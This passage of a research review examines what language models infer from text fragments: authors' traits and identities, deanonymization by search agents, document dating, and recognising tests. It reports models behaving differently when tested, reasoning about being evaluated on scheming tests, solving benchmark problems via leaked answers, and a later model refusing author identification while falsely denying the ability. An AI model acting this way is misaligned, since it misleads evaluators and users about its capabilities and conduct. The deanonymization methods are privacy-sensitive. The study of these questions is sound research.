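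A correlation of .29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the differences between people. If the scores follow bell curves, a model this accurate would correctly place someone above or below the median on a trait about 59 per cent of the time. That is poor for 3,400 words, given that GPT-3.5 identified gender with 86 per cent accuracy from 300 words.

The users' friends did no better. In the 68 cases where a Facebook friend had also filled in a questionnaire about the user, the friend's ratings correlated with the user's own at .30. Friends know far more about a person than status updates contain, so the limit may lie partly in the questionnaires, because people's views of themselves may not closely match their visible behaviour.

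*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found even weaker results with transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 518 people's scores on a ten-item questionnaire taken in the same session, and no correlation was above .27. Among the five broad traits, only conscientiousness had a correlation above .15 in the main test.

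### What more text adds

A longer text usually contains more clues, but accuracy doesn't rise in proportion. Suppose each sentence gives an independent clue worth half a bit, which is about what Agarwalla and Sayer's classifiers got from a whole Reddit comment. Suppose also that a reader starts from even odds and the clues all point the same way. The reader is then 67 per cent sure after two sentences, 80 after four, 89 after six and 94 after eight. The first two sentences add 17 points to the reader's confidence, and the last two add 5.

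Clues also repeat one another. Someone who mentions the same football team in every message gives only one clue to where they live. If the first sentence is worth half a bit and each later sentence is worth half as much as the one before, the total never reaches one bit, and the reader never gets past 67 per cent, however long the text is.

Few researchers have measured how accuracy changes with the number of words. Zhu and colleagues' interviews provide the clearest comparison. With 100 tokens of transcript, the correlations for most traits were below .06. With 1,000 tokens, they reached about .22 for the two best-predicted traits, but the full transcript did not improve on this. Peters and Matz likewise got much of their final accuracy from the first 20 status updates, or about 340 words, although accuracy for most traits kept improving slowly after that.

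For tweets, accuracy levelled off almost at once. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), using three tweets instead of one raised accuracy from 51 to 52 per cent for age, from 95 to 97 for gender and from 77 to 80 for race or ethnicity. But the model also had each user's name and profile description. A first name often indicates gender, so the tweets could add little.

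Chat histories are longer than essays and closer to what a deployed model receives. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Llama 3.3 to filter out messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, then had the same model infer age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored its inferences by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives larger groups more weight.

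| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Simple trained classifier | Llama 3.3 | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 5% |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 70% |

The last column gives the share of a donor's messages after which the model's answer was right and stayed right. Donors had sent roughly 1,000 messages each on average, so even the smallest share the team tested, 5 per cent, is about 50 messages, which is not a short text. The overall figure for gender does not show that the model needed 5 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. A model that assumes everyone is a man will be right about every man from the first message, so the faster result for men may come partly from a default rather than from clues in the text.

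Age again needed the most text, and even with whole histories Llama hardly beat the simple classifier. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about software or finance. More text doesn't fix this error, because a woman who writes software will keep asking about software, and each question looks like further evidence that she is a man. In the dashboard study, too, accuracy rose steadily over the conversation for men but hardly at all for women. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models similarly misjudged the age of young authors who wrote formally.

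Models can also lose information given early in a conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes conversations in which users stated a fact about themselves at the start and then discussed neutral topics. Probes recovered the fact from Llama more than 90 per cent of the time throughout, but their accuracy on age for OLMo, another open model, had dropped to 67 per cent by the end.

Requests also repeat themselves. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that only about one follow-up message in five, in the conversations it analysed, added a new dimension to the user's request. This finding concerns the content of the request rather than its author, so it is closer to the situation of a worker who sees only a fragment of a task. How much the worker can infer depends less on the fragment's length than on how many different clues it contains. A thousand body temperatures reveal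 little more about the purpose of a task than twelve do, but one column heading that names a drug could reveal a great deal.

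## Known writers: naming the author from a few sentences

Naming a writer takes far more evidence than guessing their gender or age group, because there are thousands or millions of possible people instead of a few options. In April 2026, several people reported that in informal tests, Claude Opus 4.7, a chat model Anthropic had just released, could name them from short pieces of their unpublished writing.

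The best-known report came from Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has published a great deal under her own name. Whenever a major new model comes out, she pastes in unpublished drafts and asks it to guess the author. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) dates her tests of Opus 4.7 to the middle of April. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, gives these results:

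| Text | Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a political column (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not given |

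She used a private chat mode with memory switched off. She got the same answer for the column through the API, which bypasses the chat website, and a friend got it on his own computer. The article gives one answer per model and text, so it doesn't show how often each model would be right.

Opus 4.7 could not name Piper's friends who publish little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people those friends knew. When she gave it a friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members of the chat, including Piper herself. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their social circle. Friends also talk about the same things, which could explain the guesses too. A worker might similarly infer the industry a fragment came from but not the company that sent it.

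Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, who found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, but fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), who describes himself as a very minor internet personality, reports that Claude named him from two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever written about online.

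### Two messages from a Finnish researcher

In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi told the model that he was testing whether language models could identify him from his writing. He then gave it two short messages to friends, out of context and translated from Finnish. In 30 runs, Opus named him 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once, and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer on LessWrong, 17 times.

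The two messages behind the result of 12 out of 30 contained strong clues about who wrote them. One used the word "truesight", which is mostly LessWrong jargon. The other said that the writer had given Claude a list of about 20 Finns and asked which of them had written a text. Once Opus had inferred that the writer was probably a Finn from LessWrong who experiments with language models, it had few names left to choose from. Picking one person out of Finland's 5.6 million takes about 22 bits of evidence, while picking one out of three equally likely people takes only 1.6. When Järviniemi used only the first message, in the original Finnish, Opus named Sotala in 23 of 30 runs and Järviniemi (or "Oliver Järviniemi") in 4.

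Longer texts gave better results. Opus consistently named him from about 500 English words on building a bot for Goofspiel, a card game. He had published code for the game in January 2026, the month Opus's training data reportedly ends, so the model might have remembered the connection. But it still named him in all six runs after he removed the passages about the game. It also named him in five of six runs from an unusual proof of Pythagoras' theorem written in Finnish, which is less surprising because he is well known in Finnish mathematics competitions.

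Järviniemi shortened another of his texts, about the philosophy of science, from the end until Opus stopped naming him. Opus named him in 6 of 12 runs before he removed one sentence, and in 0 of 12 after. In that sentence, he wonders whether he dismisses something as "non-Objective" or is only anxious that other people would. He takes the drop as a sign that Opus used style as well as meaning.

Removing the sentence removed its content as well as its unusual phrasing, so the drop doesn't show which mattered. It also doesn't show that this sentence held most of the evidence, because when two names are almost tied, a fraction of a bit can decide which one comes first. The sample is also small. A model that was still right 20 per cent of the time would miss all 12 runs about 7 per cent of the time.

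The previous version, Opus 4.6, named Järviniemi from the two short messages in three of six runs. It named him from the proof in one of six runs and never from the two English texts. In this small sample, the newer model's advantage is clearer on the longer texts than on the two messages.

### How much the prompt gave away

Piper said in her prompt that the passage was part of a series of tests of how many words the model needs to identify an author. Few people run such tests, and many of them write about AI. One of her readers suggested that Opus might have learned from its training data that Piper runs these tests, and so considered her first.

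Context in the prompt could make the author much easier to identify. Suppose, with invented figures, that Piper starts as one of a million equally likely authors. The text would need to supply about 20 bits of information to give her a 50% chance of being the author. If the prompt alone raises her chance to 1 in 100, the text would need to supply only about 7 bits.

Models also tend to guess the same few names. Järviniemi gave Opus the sentence "This topic came up in a discussion with my mother last week" and told it that it had to guess the author. When it gave a name, the most common one seemed to be Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with LessWrong's readers. Gwern, a writer who has discussed truesight for years, found that ChatGPT-4, an earlier model, named famous machine-learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who write nothing like him. He attributes this to mode collapse, in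 which chat training narrows a model's answers to a small set.

Rauno Arike, an Estonian LessWrong user, tried Järviniemi's test with pairs of his own messages. He kept one message the same and wrote three versions of the other, each revealing that he was Estonian. Opus usually guessed Kaarel Hänni for two of the versions. It guessed Arike in 7 of 10 runs for the third, which differed mainly in mentioning MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. When he changed Estonia to Finland in that version, the guesses split evenly between Arike and Järviniemi. The facts in these messages seem to have mattered more than the style.

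Still, the prompt and the favourite names can't explain everything. Stevens could not get Claude to name him from his prompt alone, without the two paragraphs. Piper and McArdle both found that identifying the author took more words of fiction than of other writing, which would be odd if the text made no difference. Järviniemi also used the same prompt before and after he removed the decisive sentence.

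A better test would put texts by many authors, including unknown ones, into the same prompt. If Opus often answered "Kelsey Piper" for other people's work, its correct guesses about her would be much weaker evidence that it recognizes her writing.

### Failed replications and a larger test

Other people's results were mixed. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Werdmüller reports that Claude named him from a few paragraphs about the open social web and newsroom diversity, which he often writes about. Given a piece of his short fiction, Claude listed several famous authors, none as a confident match. Another user was named in four of eight tests and thought the subject matter had given him away each time. Someone else was not identified even from a full unpublished draft.

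One reader who tried Piper's passage first got Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias, then noticed that his account settings listed writers he liked. After he deleted the list, Opus repeatedly named Piper. Stray context can therefore prevent a correct identification as well as help one. The published successes are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about the test when the model names them.

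Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran a systematic test on news articles in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Stylometry means identifying or describing authors by measurable habits of style, such as average sentence length or the share of words that appear only once. Their system used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It searched the web for 20 possible authors, collected samples of their work, and compared style measurements to pick one.

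The system did not name a single author correctly. The main problem was the search, since the list of 20 candidates included the real author for only 1.2 per cent of 1,000 articles. When the researchers gave the system a prepared database of journalists and their articles, the list included the real author 78 per cent of the time, but the first guess was right for only 7.8 per cent of articles.

The system did much better at deciding whether a particular journalist had written an article. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 with 500 samples of that journalist's work and 0.67 with 10. A perfect score is 1, and the researchers treat roughly 0.5 as chance.

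Differences between the tests may help explain why these results look so different from Piper's. Newspapers edit their reporters into a similar style, and the dataset included many journalists whose writing a model was unlikely to have learned to recognize. Opus 4.7 is also a newer model than GPT-4.1. Zhang and Zhang's results are a better guide to how well the older model could identify an ordinary published writer, while Piper's show how well a newer one can identify someone with a lot of writing in its training data.

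Style seems to matter more for naming a journalist than for inferring attributes. After simple paraphrasing, the right author was among the top three guesses for 3.5 per cent of articles, down from 15.6 per cent. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered accuracy at inferring attributes by only three or four points.

### Linking whole profiles with search tools

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave models far more information. Deanonymization means finding out who is behind an anonymous account. The team started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised everything each user had posted and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A second model then searched the web for the person.

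It identified 226 of the 338 users correctly, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. But these users had published their identities, so they were probably less careful about what they revealed than people who want to stay anonymous.

The team also tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews from a partly redacted set that Anthropic had published. They judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, but had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

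For a larger experiment, the team took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The method has four steps:

- A model extracts facts about each user from their posts.
- A search finds the 100 accounts whose facts are most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
- One model picks the best match from those 100, and a stronger model checks it.
- The stronger model's confidence determines whether the system gives an answer.

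With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, the system found 45 per cent of the accounts. Similarity search alone found 4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from reasoning about a shortlist. An older method, first used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

The amount of text mattered too. In another experiment, the team split film fans' Reddit comments into two profiles by forum and tried to match the halves. At 90 per cent precision (90 per cent of the answers were right), they matched 3 per cent of users who mentioned only one film in both halves and 48 per cent of those who mentioned at least ten. The one-film case is closer to what a reader could learn from a single fragment.

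Most of these experiments assume that the right person is among the candidates. In practice, they may not be, and this makes a correct answer less likely. Let π be the share of searches that have a match to find, R the share of those that end in the right answer, and W the share that end in a wrong one. Let F be the share of searches without a match that still end in an answer. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

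If R is 50 per cent and W and F are both 1 per cent, 98 per cent of the answers are right when every search has a match, but only 33 per cent are right when one search in 100 has a match. The same thing happens when a chatbot has to name the author of any text it receives. Most people have published too little for it to identify them, so most of the names it gives will be wrong, as they were for Piper's friends.

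Lermen and colleagues argue that models mainly reduce the work needed to deanonymize someone. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but few people would justify hours of an investigator's time. The clues were mostly what users said about themselves, such as their jobs and interests, and writing style mattered less. The models may have seen some of the posts in training, but they did better when allowed to reason for longer, so memory probably doesn't fully explain the results.

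### Claude Opus 4.8 stops guessing

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, several people found it worse than Opus 4.7 at naming authors, or less willing to try. Stevens, who posts on LessWrong as Smaug123, got many more refusals. He reports in *Smaug123′s Shortform* that the model insisted it couldn't do the task and suggested that people who claimed otherwise were mistaken or trying to manipulate it. When it did guess, it never named him, even when he matched the prompts that had worked before as closely as he could.

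Another writer needed four turns to persuade Opus 4.8 to guess, and its first 20 guesses did not include him. Opus 4.7 named him immediately from the same prompt. But Opus 4.8 had earlier named him from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it had not completely lost the ability.

Users proposed several explanations. Anthropic may have trained the model not to identify people, to protect their privacy, or not to guess when unsure, to reduce false statements. The training data may have changed, perhaps to include more machine-written text and less text by identifiable people. Or Opus 4.8 may be worse at a range of tasks, since it reportedly also scored lower on a benchmark unrelated to identifying authors.

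These explanations predict different results on tests that nobody seems to have published:

| Explanation | When asked for a name | When choosing from a short list of authors | On unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training not to identify people | Refuses or avoids the right name | About as good as Opus 4.7, unless it also avoids the right name here | No change |
| Training not to guess | Refuses more, but its guesses are at least as accurate | About as good as Opus 4.7 | Also declines other uncertain questions |
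| Different training data | Gives wrong names | Worse | Little change |
| General decline | Gives wrong names | Worse | Worse |

Stevens's wrong guesses don't fit the second explanation well, because a model that was only more cautious should still have named him sometimes. But he had noticed that Opus 4.7's success rate seemed to vary over time, so a few failures may not mean much.

Rewording the request could help show whether a model is refusing to name an author or has lost the ability to. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 usually refused when they told it to deanonymize an author, but often agreed to compare an article's style with that of known authors. Anthropic could also compare the model before and after its chat training. If a linear probe could still identify the author from the final model's activations, the model would have kept information that its answers did not show.

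In most tests of a later model, Claude Fable 5, users have instead given it a name and asked what it knows about that person. It recognised several AI researchers who are not especially famous. One of them noticed that the model sometimes recalled him in its reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, and then refused to say anything about him. These results do not show that Fable could recognise the researchers' writing. In *Kinship, Not Recognition*, Fable could not recall a blog that was apparently in its training data and offered only a general impression of the genre. This account is weak evidence because Fable wrote it.

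### Right names with the wrong reasons

The reasons that models gave Piper were often nonsense. Claude's explanation for her film review was that effective altruists, whose movement she has written about, famously love the film. She doubts that they do. ChatGPT's explanation for her college essay was that it was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living.

Piper thinks that the models invented these reasons afterwards. This is plausible because a model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. After "Kelsey Piper", it is likely to continue with the sort of reason a human detective might give, which may not match the calculation that produced the name. People can also struggle to explain how they recognised a voice on the phone. We therefore can't reliably judge whether a model used the text by how good its explanation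 is.

A model's claim that it can't do something is also unreliable. Stevens says that Opus 4.7 firmly believes it can't identify authors, and that some people had to encourage it before it would answer. Yet it reliably named him without encouragement. In a separate chat, it answered that it knew nothing about him, but this is weaker evidence of unreliability because that chat didn't contain the two paragraphs.

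A model may sometimes come close to the right name without giving it. In 14 of Järviniemi's 30 runs, Opus's reasoning mentioned Oliver Habryka but ruled him out because he isn't Finnish. Järviniemi, whose first name is Olli, suspects that the model had half-recognised him but couldn't produce his name, especially since other Olivers came up in similar tests. But Habryka runs LessWrong, so his name might have come up anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require giving Opus similar messages by Finns with other first names and counting how often an Oliver comes up.

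## Headlines and test prompts: inferring the date and whether the input is a test

The experiments so far concern a text's author, but a worker given one fragment of a task may also learn from the text's date and purpose. If it can tell when the task was written, it may connect the task with events of that time. It also knows part of the task's purpose if it can tell that the task is only a test.

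### Dating a text by events and by style

*It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, describes document dating as using a document's content to estimate when it was written. A text can reveal its date through words and phrasing typical of a period, or by mentioning events, products or people that the reader can date. Such mentions work like the local knowledge in a Reddit comment.

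Events are usually the more precise clue, but they date the subject of a text, not the text itself. An article about the sinking of the Titanic can't be older than April 1912, but it could have been written at any time since. The survey therefore treats finding the time a document is about as a separate problem from finding when it was written. The two dates are closest in news, because reporters usually write soon after the event.

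*Time-R1* (2025), a project on models' reasoning about time, gives a model a news headline and a short abstract and has it name the year and month of the event. The prompt suggests recalling related events and their dates, and requires a best guess even when the information is ambiguous, so the model may give dates it would not offer unasked.

In one experiment, *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested how precisely models could date events taken from Wikipedia's pages about individual years. Larger models did better, but performance fell by 27 per cent or more when the answer had to include the exact day instead of only the year. Getting from the right year to the right day takes another 8.5 bits of information. A short description seldom contains that much, so the model has to remember the event. It can do this for events on Wikipedia, but not for a meeting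 at a private company.

Dating texts by vocabulary is much older than language models. The survey describes a 2005 method that modelled word frequencies in texts from different periods, then looked for the period that best matched a new document.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, predicts a text's date with a classifier trained on 4,325 human-written texts from 1700 to 2020. The classifier reads up to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and chooses among 36 ten-year periods, a choice of about five bits. If it assigns a date of 1907 to a passage meant to sound like 1880, it may also date genuine passages from 1880 too late. The benchmark therefore compares the error with the classifier's errors on genuine texts.

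This classifier comes closest to dating text by style, but it can also use the subject matter. For example, a passage about railway timetables can't be from 1700, whatever its style.

Style would reveal little about the date of most fragments, because nearly all the tasks people give to language models are from the past few years, and all would fall within ten years. A mention of a new law or a product launch could narrow the date to a few months.

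### The year a model assumes

To place a fragment in time, a worker also needs an estimate of today's date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tense to measure this estimate. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the past tense was less likely.

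Across 13 base models, the estimated year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Asking base models for the year directly worked less well. The small model OLMo2-1B's answers varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt, and became consistent only after the model was trained to follow instructions.

Putting the date in a model's prompt affects the year it gives more than the verb tenses it uses. Researchers trained a version of OLMo2-1B with the current year in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They then tested it with the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the stated year correctly in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7 per cent. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got the tenses right for 53 per cent of the years.

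A worker whose fragment contains no date probably treats the end of its training as the present, even if people are still using it a year later. The assumed date can affect behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention the risk that someone could manipulate the year a model assumes it is to set off a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger.

A fragment may also mention an event that does not appear in the model's training data. If the event sounds important, it may have happened after the training data ended, or someone may have invented it for a story or a test. An unfamiliar event is therefore ambiguous evidence about the date, and it can make real work look artificial.

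### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input is a test and not real use. Researchers worry about it mainly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which makes the result misleading. It is relevant here as an example of a model inferring what a text is for.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) included an early version of this task. Models had to say whether short excerpts came from an evaluation or from deployment (real use).

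For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models in that study reached an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools, the best score was 0.95. The human comparison score was about 0.92 overall, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes the human comparison as an upper bound.

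Li and colleagues then tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts, 413 of them tests. A model read each transcript and answered several questions about it, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The model's rating was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The team picked up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because the questions that worked best for one model sometimes worked badly for another.

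The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78, GPT-5.4 scored 0.83, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

These figures make the ratings look more accurate than they are. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to sorting 81 per cent of an even mix correctly, and 0.76 corresponds to 69 per cent. At 81 per cent, a verdict of "test" provides about two bits of evidence. If only one conversation in 100 were a test, 96 per cent of the conversations judged to be tests would be real.

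The mix of transcripts may also have helped the models. About three quarters of the tests were chat-style, many of them short questions and answers, while more than 40 per cent of the real conversations were agentic, mostly coding sessions. A model can classify many of the transcripts correctly by telling an exam question from a coding session.

In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding conversations and mistook them for tests about half the time. Their judgments depended partly on which model had written the replies, and all six found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The team then kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply. In this setup, the requests that users had sent to Opus 4.5 instead looked the most like tests, with an average rating of 0.49, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for requests to the other models.

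The replies had therefore supplied much of the evidence. A worker sees only its fragment and would have to manage without that clue.

### Benchmark format as a cue

Researchers have also looked for differences in models' activations between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can separate the two, although nobody had explicitly trained the models to tell them apart. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models.

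But a probe trained on exam questions and chat messages may detect only the exam format. Devbunova tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned to distinguish questions in well-known benchmarks from real users' chatbot requests. A second probe's training data also included real requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. The table gives the share of each kind of text that each probe classified as a test.

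| Text | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe misclassified nearly all the rewritten requests as tests. The rewriting kept the original request but often added a fixed structure, such as four answer options. When Devbunova instead gave the requests a formal, academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

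The second probe may have learned to recognise the four datasets rather than the difference between testing and use. The opening line of a dialogue contains no test question, so it is hard to see what could reveal that it came from a test.

Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from safety benchmarks as a test. This conflicts with earlier probing work, which found that safety tests were easy to identify. Many harmful requests have no answer options or other exam structure, so a probe that relies on structure would miss them. These results describe only the probes, so the model might use other clues to identify tests.

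Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers, then used a larger model to sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial details, such as mock websites. In the largest models, with about 12 billion parameters or more, this share was about 60 per cent, and another 35 per cent of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out why someone would ask the question.

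The researchers also estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to the verdict, and the results support the trend. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in the larger Phi-3 Medium, so the evidence was spread more widely through the text in the larger model.

Evidence that is spread out is harder to edit away. When Singh and Chaudhary rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, the models reclassified only 48 per cent of them as real use on average. Also changing the models' activations directly raised the figure to 71 per cent, but someone who sends fragments to a commercial model usually cannot do that.

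### What a test is for

A reader who starts from even odds gains at most one bit of information by learning whether a text is a test. Inferring the purpose of a whole task could mean choosing among thousands of possibilities, and recognising what a test measures is closer to that problem.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, starting a new session for each batch so that the model couldn't see the earlier items. This resembles splitting a task among isolated workers. From five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the questions as coming from a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 45 per cent of the time.

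This purpose was easy to infer because personality questionnaires are common in training data and all five items came from the same one. The accuracy doesn't measure how often the models would mistake other questions about a person for a personality survey.

The models' answers changed as the batches grew. When given 20 items in a session rather than one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, more agreeable and less anxious. Its scores moved towards the socially desirable end by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is a very large shift.

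When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answer to a single item shifted about as much as when it saw five items together. This suggests that much of the shift came from inferring the purpose, rather than from other effects of seeing several items, such as the model keeping its answers consistent. Paraphrased items gave similar results, so the models were probably not just recalling the published wording.

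The comparison between one item and several is encouraging for a scheme that relies on isolation, because a worker with one item behaved as though it had less idea of the purpose than a worker with five. But it also shows that a worker may need only a few related pieces before the purpose affects its answers.

Measuring what a model has inferred about purpose is difficult because the result depends on the question. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, one on software bugs and the other (GDPval) on professional tasks. When asked whether the likely motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance, GPT-5.4 chose measurement in at most 5 per cent of cases. But it chose "benchmark" in more than 89 per cent when asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production.

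These answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because a test can consist of a practical task, and a model can recognise both the task and where it came from. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that GPT-5.4 had not recognised the tests.

Models can also draw different conclusions from the same clue. One GDPval task asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and added, "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this sentence as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical because real work also involves review. A sentence accidentally left in a fragment could similarly determine one worker's conclusion but barely affect another's.

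### Noticing a test without being asked

In most of these experiments, the researchers asked the model whether it was seeing a test. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. The question can also suggest the answer, but if that raises the ratings of tests and real conversations equally, the AUROC doesn't change.

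Models do sometimes mention the possibility on their own. Li and colleagues list several cases:

- In 2024, Claude 3 Opus suggested during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a sentence as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own aims.
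- The share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of its training.

Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned a test less than 1 per cent of the time. As with authors' names, they may have recognised tests more often than they mentioned them.

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that a model answers by searching the web. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the benchmark while working on it. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task is an evaluation.

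Anthropic rechecked the results for a multi-agent version of the system and flagged 11 problems that it had solved in an unintended way. When the company removed the leaked material and ran those problems again, the system still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Losing three problems lowered the score by 0.24 points, which implies that the benchmark has about 1,250 problems and that the 11 flagged ones make up just under 1 per cent.

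A model can come across a leaked answer during an ordinary search, so an unintended solution does not always mean that it recognised the benchmark. A model may also recognise the benchmark and still solve the problem as intended, which the recheck would not count. The 1 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, but it suggests that such recognition seldom changed the score.

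In BrowseComp, the model also had web search, which an isolated worker lacks. A model with web search can look for the source of its task, and each search can add evidence. To isolate a worker, the person splitting the task would also have to cut off its search tools, or the worker could recover some of the removed context.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

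### Whether an ordinary subtask looks like a test

Well-known tests are unusually easy to recognise because they have a fixed format and many are public, so a model may have seen the questions or descriptions of them in training. A subtask from a company's private project is unlikely to match the training data as closely. None of these studies gave a model one piece of a larger task and asked what the whole was for, so their scores can't be applied directly to a worker that sees only a subtask.

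The fixed format may carry over to subtasks, however. Someone who splits thousands of tasks will probably use a program or a model to write the subtasks, and it may put each one into the same template. Devbunova's probe detected benchmark structure in nearly every rewritten request, even though the original requests came from real users. A model that had seen a scheme's template in training might similarly infer that its fragment belonged to a larger task.

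The worker would not be able to identify the larger task from this. A template used for every customer's subtasks contains no information about the customer. But if a hospital's subtasks use one template and a bank's use another, a worker that knows the templates can tell which of the two a subtask came from, even when its words don't reveal the source.

A worker could also mistake real work for a test. One question Li and colleagues used was whether a conversation has spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone or follow-ups that react to earlier replies. A subtask written by a program has none of these. The team also dropped a question from the earlier benchmark because it relied on the assumption that real requests always come from a person, and so misclassified automated ones, such as those from an email-sorting system. Most subtasks would be automated requests.

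Isolating a subtask makes the confusion more likely, because it often leaves a short, self-contained question with a required answer format, much like an exam item. The temperature conversion, for example, could easily be mistaken for a test question.

A worker that wrongly infers it is being tested might change its answers, as GPT-4 did on personality questions when it was told that they came from a survey. Giving the worker a reason for the subtask could make the subtask look more like real use, but a true reason would reveal part of the purpose that isolation was meant to hide.

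## Model-written text: recovering the prompt behind it

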